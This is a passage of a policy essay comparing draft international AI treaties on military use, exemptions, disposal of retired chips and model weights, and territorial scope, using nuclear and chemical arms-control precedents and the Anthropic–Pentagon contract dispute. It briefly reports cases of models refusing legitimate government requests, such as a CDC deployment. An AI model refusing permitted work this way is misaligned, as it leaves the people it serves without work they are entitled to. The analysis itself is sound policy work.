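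*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, is a variant of the same design that would be easier for an army to accept. Its international agency would keep information about declared training runs confidential unless it found a violation. A run could go ahead if the agency didn't respond to a report within 30 days, though the agency could extend that period. Armies would still have to trust the agency's staff.

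The MIRI draft makes one real concession to armed forces. Scher and colleagues expect that militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres, some of which may have nothing to do with AI. Article VII therefore lets the technical body vary its checks according to how sensitive a site is for national security. A sensitive site might have more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreign inspectors, but the ban on large training runs would still apply there.

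Scher and colleagues admit that other parties might see this as unfair. It would also put the lightest checks where a rival would most expect cheating. Elsewhere in their commentary, they give military facilities as an example of places where states may be unable to gather intelligence on each other, and suggest relying partly on whistleblowers.

### Exceptions, and a licence to use force

Neither the compute-cap treaty nor the MIRI draft has an exemption for national security. The MIRI draft allows exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and for anything else that the technical body's director-general considers safe. These exceptions aren't limited to civilians. An army that wanted to train a large navigation system for driverless trucks could apply for one, and approval would depend on whether the system was a step towards superintelligence.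 The draft also encourages research on specific applications, including "robotics for specific tasks", and doesn't limit this research to civilian uses.

Like many arms control treaties, the MIRI draft lets a party withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The party must give 12 months' notice. During those months it would have to hand over its larger groups of AI chips or make them permanently unusable, so a state at war couldn't withdraw to get a bigger model quickly.

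The compute-cap treaty has no procedure for exempting particular activities. It lets governments add stricter rules of their own, including rules for AI in particular fields, so a state could restrict its own army's use of permitted models. Article IX also commits the parties to negotiate in good faith on ending an AI arms race, but it doesn't define an arms race or set a deadline, so a government could comply for years without changing anything its army does.

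The two drafts differ most on the use of force. Under the compute-cap treaty, states report suspected violations to the UN Security Council and settle disputes by peaceful means. The United States and China can each veto Council action, so reporting would be of little use against the two countries that matter most. If a party has credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence, Article XII of the MIRI draft allows it, as a last resort, to sabotage, seize or bomb their hardware. The other parties agree not to treat such an attack as aggression. The attacker has to keep its action proportionate and explain it publicly, and may not use it to take territory or change a regime.

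Scher and colleagues point to precedents such as the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They argue that spelling out the threat makes deterrence clearer and allows the treaty to set limits on it. Article XII makes the agreement depend on armed forces for enforcement, whereas the Antarctic Treaty kept military measures out of the area it covered. The draft would also allow an army to use a permitted AI model to plan one of these strikes.

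### Who would decide the hard cases?

If a draft has no rules on military use, the institution's governing body decides the hard cases. In the MIRI draft, this is an Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China. It acts by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions. China could therefore block an exception for the American army's truck project, and the United States could block one for a Chinese project. In the variant from If Anyone Builds It, the council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, and an exception needs a two-thirds vote. Ten countries could therefore approve a military project even if the United States or China objected.

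Forethought's draft would weight votes by investment. The United States would hold 52%, the other eight founding members would share 15%, and the rest would go to other countries and investors, with no votes for companies. The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could block them but not pass them alone. The draft doesn't specify whether giving a member's army access to a model that the project had already deployed would be an ordinary or a major decision. If it were ordinary, the United States could approve it alone.

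Forethought's proposal relies partly on the location of the hardware to constrain the United States. Half of the project's computing capacity would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries, and the leaders of all the founding members would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that no one could use the weights unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These measures are meant to stop one government from seizing the system, and they wouldn't restrict an army that used it with the members' permission.

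Plan A also uses geography and shutdown switches, but it gives the switches to the rival. According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the plan would put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where each side's hardware would be vulnerable. The AI Futures Project calls the result mutually assured compute destruction. Friedman objects that the plan treats the host countries as convenient land, although they have their own interests, and that vulnerability doesn't necessarily make rivals behave more calmly.

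The online critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a more basic complaint, that Plan A has no procedure for deciding which uses of compute to prohibit. It quotes an episode set in 2031, in which a Chinese company finds a promising way to make models learn on the job. American regulators want to ban the method, Chinese regulators don't, and the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until China gives way. In the scenario, governments end up banning whatever a majority of nations consider unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout". The critique argues that agreements between equals are supposed to narrow this kind of bargaining, and that governments would hesitate to expose their economies to destruction without an agreement that does so.

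One of the plan's authors answered that the group had debated how much structure to include and thought a loose arrangement was still better than the present situation. The author also offered to adopt a better system if someone designed one. That answer is reasonable for research methods that every government might come to see as dangerous, but less convincing for military uses, since a government may want to keep a targeting system precisely because its rivals find it threatening. The critique also suggests that a country might destroy everyone's compute for reasons unrelated to safety, for instance because its own economy depended less on chips, so the shutdown switches could themselves become weapons.

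### Should an international consortium be exempt?

Several proposals would let one international body build AI systems that they forbid everyone else to build. Scholefield and colleagues describe three. Miotti and Wasil, in a policy paper separate from the compute-cap treaty, propose a Multinational AGI Consortium that could exceed the limit. Bilge proposes a Joint AI Safety Laboratory, and Cass-Beggs and others propose a joint lab for models that exceed a "tolerable" level of risk. The last two proposals also set a higher limit that even the joint body couldn't cross, though Cass-Beggs and others would lift theirs once adequate safety measures existed.

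The compute-cap treaty doesn't include the consortium, but it could lead to something similar. Article VI commits states to negotiate the creation of an agency to research "highly powerful" AI. The agency could lift the moratorium if it acquired "compelling evidence" that it could build AGI and superintelligence safely. The article doesn't specify whether the agency could build such systems to study them.

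One critic argued that any such exemption contradicts the reason for the cap, which is that nobody, including international organisations, knows how to build AGI safely. The critic also argued that countries will want to exceed a limit for their own critical projects if it is low enough that doing so is clearly safe, while a limit so high that nobody can be sure isn't safe for the consortium to exceed either. The critic thought the public could accept a rule with no exceptions, even for national security or curing cancer, but not the argument that something is dangerous and so a more responsible group should build it.

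Forethought tentatively argues the opposite. A joint project with a monopoly could slow down at dangerous moments, and its members would feel less pressure to develop dangerous military applications. To stay ahead, the project would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than otherwise, and it would eventually build superintelligence. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner and that a bureaucratic project might be incompetent enough to lose control of it.

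Scher and colleagues are closer to the critic because they think no regulator or international body knows how to align advanced AI with human values. But they don't rule out a globally monitored development project permanently, since they list one among the possible conditions for lifting their restrictions. They disagree with Forethought largely about whether safety research has to succeed before the project starts.

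The critic's argument is strong against a consortium that could exceed the limit from the first day, because international membership doesn't provide the missing knowledge. The argument is weaker against a body that must first produce evidence of safety, although it is unclear how much evidence anyone could gather without building the systems.

A consortium also raises a military problem that a universal ban doesn't. Its members would control the only models above the limit, and their armies would want to use them. Forethought's promise about sovereignty would rule out some military use and leave the members to decide on the rest. The IAEA's Statute has a stricter rule, which forbids using the agency's help for any military purpose. A consortium could put the same condition on access to its models. This would be easier to enforce than a peaceful-use clause covering all the world's compute,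 because the consortium would hold the weights and run the data centres. In Forethought's version, though, the United States would have enough votes to block the condition.

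## What would count as military use, and what as waste?

If a treaty or a consortium copied the IAEA's ban on "any military purpose", its members would still have to agree on what the phrase covers. Drafters could word such a ban in at least three ways. These clauses are simplified illustrations, not text from a published draft:

- By user: "No armed force may use covered compute."
- By purpose: "No one may use covered compute for military ends."
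- By listed use: "No one may use covered compute to make nuclear launch decisions, develop weapons of mass destruction or conduct offensive cyber operations."

The first clause depends only on who is using the chips, while the second depends on what they intend. Intent is harder to establish, but states have applied a similar rule to chemicals since 1997.

### The general-purpose criterion

The Chemical Weapons Convention had to deal with materials that have both peaceful and lethal uses. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, and armies killed soldiers with it in the First World War. The convention therefore starts by treating every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, as a chemical weapon. It then excludes chemicals that someone intends for a permitted purpose, provided that the types and quantities fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. It also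 covers ordinary industrial goods if someone intends them for chemical weapons, as OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains. (The OPCW is the organisation that administers the convention.)

The Republic of Kiribati's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 2006* (2006) copies the treaty's four permitted purposes into national law: peaceful activities such as farming and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement, and certain military purposes. The treaty text published by the OPCW allows military purposes that have no connection with chemical weapons and don't rely on a chemical's toxicity. For example, an army can keep poisonous rocket fuel because it uses the fuel for thrust.

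The criterion therefore bans one way of hurting people, whoever does it, and doesn't restrict other military activity. The closest equivalent for AI would be to ban a specific harmful use, such as choosing whom to kill, and permit the others. A clause against all "military ends" would use the same method but ban far more.

NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's authority for the convention, says the condition about types and quantities stops states from abusing the test of intent. A laboratory that claims to study nerve agents needs only grams of them, so tonnes would be hard to explain. This check would be much weaker for AI. The type of chip reveals little about its intended use. The quantity might expose a false claim, such as a hospital reserving 50,000 chips to plan staff rotas, but it wouldn't expose most military targeting.

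A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a language model uses 100 billion parameters at a time and processes 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) for each of 1,000 targets, about the number that US Central Command generated in the first day of its Iran campaign. Inference takes roughly two FLOP per parameter per token, so the job needs about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. One H100 chip running at full speed could do this in under six hours. In practice the model would need several chips to hold its weights and run more slowly, but the job would still be too small to notice among a data centre's other work.

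The convention also has three lists of chemicals. The first contains those with little or no peaceful use, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). The lists help inspectors decide what to watch most closely, but they don't limit the ban, so a new, unlisted poison is still a chemical weapon if someone means to use it as one. An AI treaty could combine a general rule and a list in the same way.

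Intent is still hard to judge. *Chemical Warfare Agents*, from the UN's disaster-risk office (UNDRR), notes that governments can't always agree on whether a programme is defensive or offensive. Cyber operations would raise the same problem, because network defenders study attackers' methods.

### Six cases under three wordings

The answers in this table are interpretations of the three illustrative clauses. They take "military ends" in the strict sense, which includes defensive activity.

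| Case | By user | By purpose | By listed use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army payroll | Banned | Unclear: it keeps an army going but is ordinary office work | Allowed |
| Logistics planning | Banned for the army, allowed for a contractor | Banned for operations, probably allowed for disaster relief | Allowed unless it supports a listed use |
| Satellite image analysis | Banned for the army, allowed for a civilian spy agency | Banned for tracking troops, allowed for forecasting harvests | Allowed unless it supports a listed use |
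| Target selection | Banned for the army, allowed for a civilian spy agency | Banned | Allowed for conventional strikes |
| Defence of military networks | Banned for the army, allowed for a contractor | Banned | Allowed unless the defenders attack in return |
| Civilian firm finding software flaws | Allowed | Allowed unless it works for a military end | Allowed unless it is preparing an attack |

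A definition based on the user would ban military payroll work, which harms nobody, but let a state continue target selection by moving it to a civilian agency. If drafters extended the definition to contractors, it would cover far more than military work. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated projects. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found no basis for such a broad ban in the law Hegseth had invoked, which lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier only from certain sensitive systems.

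American law defines national security systems by what they do. They include systems used for intelligence activities, for commanding forces, or as an integral part of a weapon. Systems critical to military missions also count, unless they are used for routine business applications such as payroll and logistics. A treaty could copy this definition to exclude payroll, but excluding logistics would be more contentious because the same software can order office chairs or schedule ammunition for an offensive.

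The purpose wording classifies most of the six cases sensibly, but only if someone knows the purpose. It is also hard to apply when the purpose changes. A relief agency might use a model to map flooded roads, and the army might use the map a week later to move tanks. Under Cheng's test of use at the time, the mapping would be civilian. The treaty would need a rule on whether the army's later use of the map was a breach, even if it needed no more compute.

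Listing uses has the opposite weakness. It leaves the army's clerical work unrestricted, but it also permits the most lethal of the six activities. Drafters could add target selection to the list, but they would then have to define "selection". A model that ranks a thousand buildings for an officer to approve doesn't fire anything, and its owners could say that the officer makes the selection.

The software firm is hard to classify under both the purpose and the listed-use wordings, because looking for a flaw is much the same work whether the finder intends to repair it or exploit it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would make its Mythos model available for defensive cybersecurity. The district court cited news reports from around the same time that the National Security Agency (NSA), a Pentagon intelligence agency, had begun deploying the model. A treaty that banned the search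 for flaws would stop companies from repairing their own products, while one that banned only attacks would let a state stockpile flaws for later use.

### What happened when a company and a ministry disagreed

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were a listed-use clause. According to the district court, in January 2026 they permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, and prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". The illustrative list above, by contrast, bans offensive cyber operations and doesn't mention autonomous weapons. Governments negotiating a list would similarly disagree about which uses are dangerous.

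In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its limits with permission for "all lawful uses". Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that it was pressing four leading companies for similar terms, even for weapons development and battlefield operations. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Security Management's *Anthropic Refusal* reports that a Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, then wrote that the department didn't want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He still insisted on "all lawful purposes". On weapons, at least, the two sides seem to have disagreed less about what the military should do than about who should decide. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department.

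The short list didn't prevent arguments about what it covered. After an Anthropic executive commented to a software supplier about the use of Claude in a military operation, Under Secretary Emil Michael said the executive had questioned a use that the contract clearly permitted. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use, and the district court found nothing in the government's records to show what the executive's concern had been. An appeals court later described what seems to be the same episode as a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an ongoing overseas operation, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

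Exceptions also caused trouble. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call Anthropic in real time to get an exception to one of the company's limits. Michael later described this as a demand for an "approval role in the operational decision chain". An army at war would probably make the same objection to a treaty body that had to approve exceptions, and would have more reason to object if a rival had a vote.

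The courts also described the technical limits differently. The district court called the Pentagon's usage policy "a purely contractual limit", since Anthropic could neither enforce it technologically nor see how the military used the model. The appeals court noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, Stanciuc reports. Both can be accurate, because a model may refuse a request that no contract forbids. In one case in 2025, the commercial version of Claude used by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem. A treaty that required models to have built-in refusals for listed hazards could easily block the work of people who protect the public from those hazards.

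The litigation hasn't settled what "lethal autonomous warfare" means, because it concerns whether the government could lawfully exclude Anthropic. In August 2026 the district court ruled for the company, finding that the government had retaliated against it for public criticism. In September the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel exclusion under a different law. The majority took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s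 Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it.

OpenAI's February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon combines all three kinds of wording. Under the terms described in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, can't use the service without a new agreement, which is a limit by user. The Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, which is a limit by purpose. The contract also lists a forbidden use, the independent direction of autonomous weapons, but forbids it only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

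That last condition matters a great deal because the Pentagon writes its own policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so later changes wouldn't loosen the limit. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, conclude from the published wording and American contract law that this appears to be wrong. OpenAI also relies on safeguards outside the wording, such as running the model only in the cloud, using its own filters, and involving security-cleared staff. If an officer approves each strike on a target list, the list would probably comply with the clause on any of these readings.

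A treaty with the same condition would let each party set its own limit by changing national policy. Drafters could avoid this by putting the standard in the treaty itself, so that changing it required the other parties' consent. They would also need a way to settle disagreements about what the standard means. A company can try to stop supplying a customer whose reading of the contract it dislikes, but a state can't take away chips that a rival owns.

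### When does the IAEA stop watching waste?

A hypothetical waste clause for AI could cover, for example, retired chips that still work, the weights of forbidden or withdrawn models, or the release of weights across borders. The more obvious danger for AI is that someone will reuse what others have discarded, whereas the concern in the Antarctic Treaty is pollution. The nuclear rules on ending safeguards address the danger of reuse directly.

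The IAEA set out those rules in *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), its model for safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under paragraph 11, which Fattah and Khlebnikov quote in *A Proposal for Technical Criteria for Termination of Safeguards*, safeguards can end once the agency determines that the material has been used up, has been diluted so far that it is no longer usable for any nuclear activity relevant to safeguards, or has become "practicably irrecoverable". A state therefore can't end safeguards simply by calling something waste.

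Nuclear material can be "practicably irrecoverable" even if a chemist could still extract it. For example, a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel leaves traces of it in liquid waste, which the operator can fix in glass. Recovering that plutonium would take a lot of effort and yield very little. Under a policy that the IAEA adopted in 1994, the decision to end safeguards depends on the type of waste, how the operator has treated it and how concentrated the nuclear material is. The agency also asks to be told if the waste is later moved or processed. It has nevertheless been hard to define "practicably irrecoverable" in a way that is objective and verifiable and doesn't weaken safeguards.

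### Retired chips

Owners often replace AI chips after only a few years, when many still work. According to notes to the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the level at which the draft prohibits training. At the same efficiency, 1,600 would take about a week. If a company replaced 100,000 H100s and lost track of 1.6% of them, whoever collected the missing chips could carry out a prohibited training run.

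Chips can meet the irrecoverability test if their owner shreds the processors and memory, because nobody could practicably put them back together and few factories could make replacements. Inspectors could watch the shredding and check serial numbers against a register. Switching the chips off wouldn't be enough, since anyone could switch them on again. Selling them in lots too small for the treaty to cover, which might be the equivalent of dilution, wouldn't be enough either, because a buyer could reassemble the lots. The notes from *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledge that people might build unmonitored clusters out of "loose" chips.

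Those notes discuss destroying chips mainly as a possible response to a party that persists in violating the treaty. They also describe inspectors checking that chips in monitored sites are powered off. A waste clause could go further by requiring owners to destroy retired chips under observation or keep them in monitored sites. Requiring destruction in every case would waste hardware that a hospital or university could run under monitoring. It would also conflict with the draft's presumption in favour of chip sales within member states. *If Anyone Builds It* explains that presumption on the ground that a chip adds to a country's capacity for only a few years. The draft already forbids sales to countries outside the treaty, so a waste clause would help most with chips that leave member states as scrap.

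These measures would not distinguish military from civilian use. They would keep old hardware away from unmonitored users, including foreign armies, but a member's own army could go on using its current chips.

### Deleted weights

Disposal is much harder to prove for model weights. An operator can overwrite a file so that nobody can restore it from that disk, but could still keep a copy elsewhere. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Nuclear inspectors can look for missing material by comparing what enters a plant with what leaves it. That method doesn't work for weights, because copying a file leaves the original complete.

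A model's developer may be unable to confirm that a military has removed every copy. In March 2026 the Pentagon's chief information officer told its departments to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days. The district court found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once it was deployed on those systems. On those facts, the company had no technical means of confirming the removal, and a foreign inspector would have even less access to a classified network.

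Someone could also train an equivalent model after the original was deleted. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, retraining after five years would take about 1/243 of the original amount. A model that was practicably irrecoverable when its owner deleted it might therefore become recoverable later, even if no copy survived. The nuclear test could apply to a single copy on a disk, but not with much confidence to the model itself.

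Deletion could still be worth requiring, because it would leave thieves fewer copies to steal and make any later use of the model clear evidence of a breach. Alternatively, a treaty could copy the IAEA Statute's rule on depositing surplus material. An international body could hold a withdrawn model in encrypted form, with several governments each keeping part of the key. Safety researchers could study the model, but the body would become an attractive target for spies, and states could still keep secret copies.

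### Weights sent abroad

Sending weights to another country resembles pollution more than storage, because a release can spread beyond anyone's control. If a developer publishes the weights openly, strangers can download them within hours, and nobody can recover the copies. The IAEA ends safeguards on nuclear waste as irrecoverable when nobody can practicably use the material. Published weights are irrecoverable in a different sense, and controls on them fail because anyone can use them.

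A ban on release would work better as a rule on transfers than as a waste clause. The compute-cap treaty already forbids transferring systems above its limit. The ban would need exceptions for ordinary business, since a cloud company might copy a permitted model to a data centre abroad as a backup or to serve local customers. It would also miss foreign users who never receive the weights, such as an army that sends intelligence reports to a model in another country and gets a target list back. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that a treaty could, if necessary, stop countries outside it from renting chips or using models remotely, but this restriction on access wouldn't affect armies inside the treaty.

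## Can the scope be drawn by territory?

A simple territorial scope clause might read, "No party may use AI chips in the zone for military purposes." It would apply to all AI chips in the zone, regardless of who owns them or how fast they are. Governments have set territorial limits on nuclear weapons since the 1950s. But an army can use chips on another continent over the internet, whereas a missile is useful only to whoever holds it.

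### Location, ownership and use

Suppose an American company builds a data centre in Kenya and rents part of it to a British government agency. The chips are in Kenya, where police can enter the building and a court can shut it down. The United States has jurisdiction over the company, so American law can restrict what it does with its property abroad. The British agency controls the computation, because its staff choose what the rented chips run. If Britain were the only one of the three countries to have signed a treaty covering compute "in the territory of the parties", the treaty would not restrict what the agency ran in Kenya.

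AI infrastructure run largely by foreign companies is becoming common. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) gives the examples of Microsoft's project in Kenya and the work of OpenAI's cloud partners in Britain. A host government can tax and inspect such a site or require data to stay in the country, but it doesn't automatically control the models that customers train there. Counts of compute need careful reading for the same reason. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, for example, tracks who owns the hardware, not who uses it.

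The table below supposes that state A has joined a treaty against military use and state B has not.

| Case | Clause on chips located in A | Clause on chips owned by A's companies | Clause on A's own use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's army uses a domestic company's chips at home | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A's army rents chips in B from a company based in B | Missed | Missed | Covered |
| B's army rents chips in A from a company based in B | Covered | Missed | Missed |
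| B's army rents chips in B from a company based in A | Missed | Covered | Missed |
| B's army copies a model made in A and runs it on its own chips | Missed | Missed | Missed |

A purely territorial clause covers only two of the five cases. Drafters can combine a territorial clause with other kinds, as Latin American governments did for nuclear weapons.

### How nuclear-weapon-free zones set their boundaries

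The *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America* (1967), or Treaty of Tlatelolco, created the first nuclear-weapon-free zone in a populated region. Article 1 requires parties to use the nuclear material and facilities "under their jurisdiction" only for peaceful purposes, and to prevent anyone from making, testing or storing nuclear weapons in their territory. Parties also promise not to take part in making, testing or possessing such weapons. This promise has no geographical limit, so it also rules out helping with a bomb programme abroad.

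The zone starts as the combined territory of the states that have joined, including their territorial seas and airspace. It grows into a much larger area, defined by latitude and longitude, once the relevant texts have been ratified by every eligible state, the outside countries with territories in the region and all the nuclear powers. The parties must also have agreed safeguards with the IAEA. The larger area extends far into the Atlantic and the Pacific, and south to the Antarctic Treaty's boundary at 60° South, but leaves out the continental United States. Governments that didn't want to wait could waive these conditions and start with their own territory.

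Four more zones followed, in the South Pacific (1985), Southeast Asia (1995), Africa (1996) and Central Asia (2006), according to the United Nations' *Overview of Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zones*. The disarmament group Article 36 (2014) notes that all five apply to the whole territory of each member, and that some also cover areas of sea.

The treaty creating Southeast Asia's nuclear-weapon-free zone covers continental shelves and exclusive economic zones, the waters where a coastal state controls fishing and drilling but foreign ships may pass. The United Nations' *Protocols to the Nuclear-Weapon-Free-Zone Treaties* records that none of the five recognised nuclear powers had signed the treaty's protocol for outside states by December 2020. They objected to including these waters and added that nobody had clearly defined them in the South China Sea. All five had, however, ratified the protocol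 that commits them to respect the Latin American zone.

Transit through a zone is another weak point. Three of the zones don't explicitly rule out the transit of nuclear weapons, and nuclear powers generally don't declare whether a ship is carrying any, the Arms Control Association reports. An AI zone would need its own rule on transit, because a foreign army's files might pass through local cables, or a cloud company might store a backup in the zone without running a model on it.

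The *Seabed Treaty* (1971) bars its parties from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction on the ocean floor more than 12 miles from the coast, or building installations there specifically designed for them. Within 12 miles, the coastal state is exempt. The Soviet Union's broader draft would also have opened every seabed installation to inspection, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The final text lets parties observe each other's activities as long as they don't interfere. If they can't tell who is responsible for a suspicious object, they can ask states in the region, then inspect it if nobody can identify its owner.

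### Chip rules that go by country

Nobody has yet created a zone for AI compute, but the United States briefly had worldwide chip export rules that varied by the buyer's country. The U.S. Department of Commerce issued these rules, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (usually called the AI Diffusion Rule), in January 2025 and has since withdrawn them.

The rule sorted countries into groups. Companies in a few favoured countries could obtain advanced chips under a general exception, but only if they and any ultimate parent company were headquartered in one of those countries. The rule restricted Chinese companies "wherever located", so a Chinese firm couldn't get round it by opening a subsidiary in Europe.

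Officials also tried to deal with remote use. A buyer using the exception had to promise not to rent out the chips for training very large models on behalf of companies from outside the list without permission. The department warned cloud companies that a foreign customer might take the finished weights abroad. But the promise covered only training, so it wouldn't have stopped a foreign army from renting the same chips to run an existing model.

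The Diffusion Rule was an export control, not a treaty. It restricted what foreigners could buy but didn't limit how the American armed forces used chips at home.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that didn't meet the safeguards of a new international AI agency. A state that came into compliance could start buying again. Belfield models this on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which makes nuclear exports conditional on IAEA safeguards.

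Because the supply chain is so concentrated, such an agreement could start with just the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield also argues that chips are hard to stockpile because each generation is soon outdated, so a state that lost access would notice quickly. The agreement would aim to prevent "compute havens", countries that attract AI developers by leaving them unregulated.

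Belfield acknowledges that the scheme could encourage smuggling and divide the world into countries that are allowed the chips and countries that are not. Belfield writes that in 2024 most assessments found smuggling to be relatively small. Those assessments now look too low, because the middle estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* is that chips smuggled into China through 2025 equal roughly a third of all China's compute. The evidence better supports Belfield's expectation that China would need years or decades to replace foreign chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as NVIDIA in 2026.

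The agreement covers risky training runs, so a state could meet the required safeguards and still use an approved model to choose targets. A treaty on military use could include the same penalty, but it would need a different duty.

### What a border does well

On land, a data centre's country is usually easy to identify. An inspector could therefore tell whether a territorial clause covered the building without checking its electricity bills or counting its chips.

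A territorial limit also doesn't need to be revised when faster chips come out. Governments have to keep revising a limit expressed in FLOP or chips, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, as Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

Drawing the scope by territory settles where the rule applies, but the treaty would still have to define which chips it covers. Belfield and co-authors estimated that the most advanced AI chips make up only about 1 in 400,000 chips, so a zone that covered "all compute" would include every phone and washing machine. The Diffusion Rule listed countries, but it needed numerical limits too. One exception let exporters send a single customer chips with a combined "total processing performance" of up to 26.9 million a year, or about 1,700 H100s.

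A territorial ban on all military use would also unintentionally cover some harmless activity. For example, if the army of a neighbouring state that had never signed the treaty kept its payroll with a cloud company that used servers in the zone, the company would have to move the payroll or ask for an exemption.

A chip's location can be checked, but imperfectly. Belfield describes how a trusted computer could send a coded question to a chip and time the answer. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a thousandth of a second, so a quick answer proves that the chip can't be very far away. This could show whether a chip is in Europe or China, but perhaps not which side of a nearby border it is on.

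Customs records are a cruder check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. The gap shows how uncertain governments may be about the hardware leaving a country, though it doesn't prove smuggling.

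### Work that crosses the border

Remote access is the most serious problem. Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute policy, explains in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that AI chips differ from missiles because their user can "dial in remotely" from anywhere. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that American export controls generally permit Chinese customers to use cloud compute outside China, subject to checks on the customer and the end use.

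The state in the earlier example, which prepares hospital rotas in the morning and a target list in the afternoon, could comply with a territorial ban on military use by keeping the rotas at home and sending the intelligence reports to a data centre abroad. The army would only have to pay a new supplier and accept some risk that the foreign company might read its data or cut off its access.

Drafters could close this gap for members by copying the last promise in Article 1 of the Treaty of Tlatelolco, so that each party agreed not to use compute anywhere for the forbidden purpose. The geographical boundary would then matter mainly for outsiders who rented chips inside it. Inspectors would have to find out what a member was doing in countries they had no right to enter.

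Model weights cross borders even more easily than requests do. A company could train a model outside a zone that banned large training runs and then legally bring in a copy, unless the treaty also banned using it. A foreign army may not need anyone's help to get a good model. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, note that some models with published weights nearly match the best closed ones in certain abilities after only about three months. They expect governments to stop such releases as models become more dangerous, which would reduce the problem for future models.

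The U.S. Department of Commerce's Diffusion Rule controlled model weights according to the origin of the hardware used to make them, rather than by territory. It covered large models that foreigners made abroad if they had used data centres with chips subject to American controls, and it applied to shipments to any country. This could work in theory because so many of the world's chips depend on American technology. A group of smaller states setting up a zone would have no such claim on models made elsewhere.

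Developers can also build outside the zone. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2026, lists announced projects of a gigawatt or more in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. Together they total almost 24 gigawatts, compared with about 30 gigawatts for all AI data centres worldwide at the start of the year. Companies won't complete all of these projects, but they clearly have other places to build. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the Emirates and 24 in the United States, not counting delays from the war with Iran. A company that left a new zone might therefore replace its capacity in about two years, and could rent from someone else in the meantime.

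Some compute may not be in any country. In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one H100. The MIRI draft would require monitoring only above 16 times that capacity. Microsoft ran more than 800 servers in a sealed cylinder on the seabed off Scotland from 2018 to 2020. The cylinder was close enough to shore that a zone including British territorial waters would have covered it, but such a zone would not cover a ship on the high seas.

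The state whose flag a ship flies has jurisdiction over it on the high seas, and the Outer Space Treaty gives the state that registers a satellite jurisdiction over it in orbit. A treaty could cover both by including ships and spacecraft that its members register. But an owner could register with a country outside the treaty, as shipping companies already register abroad to avoid taxes and labour laws. For now, renting a building in a willing country would be far easier than putting enough chips on a ship or a satellite.

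### Most of the compute is in two countries

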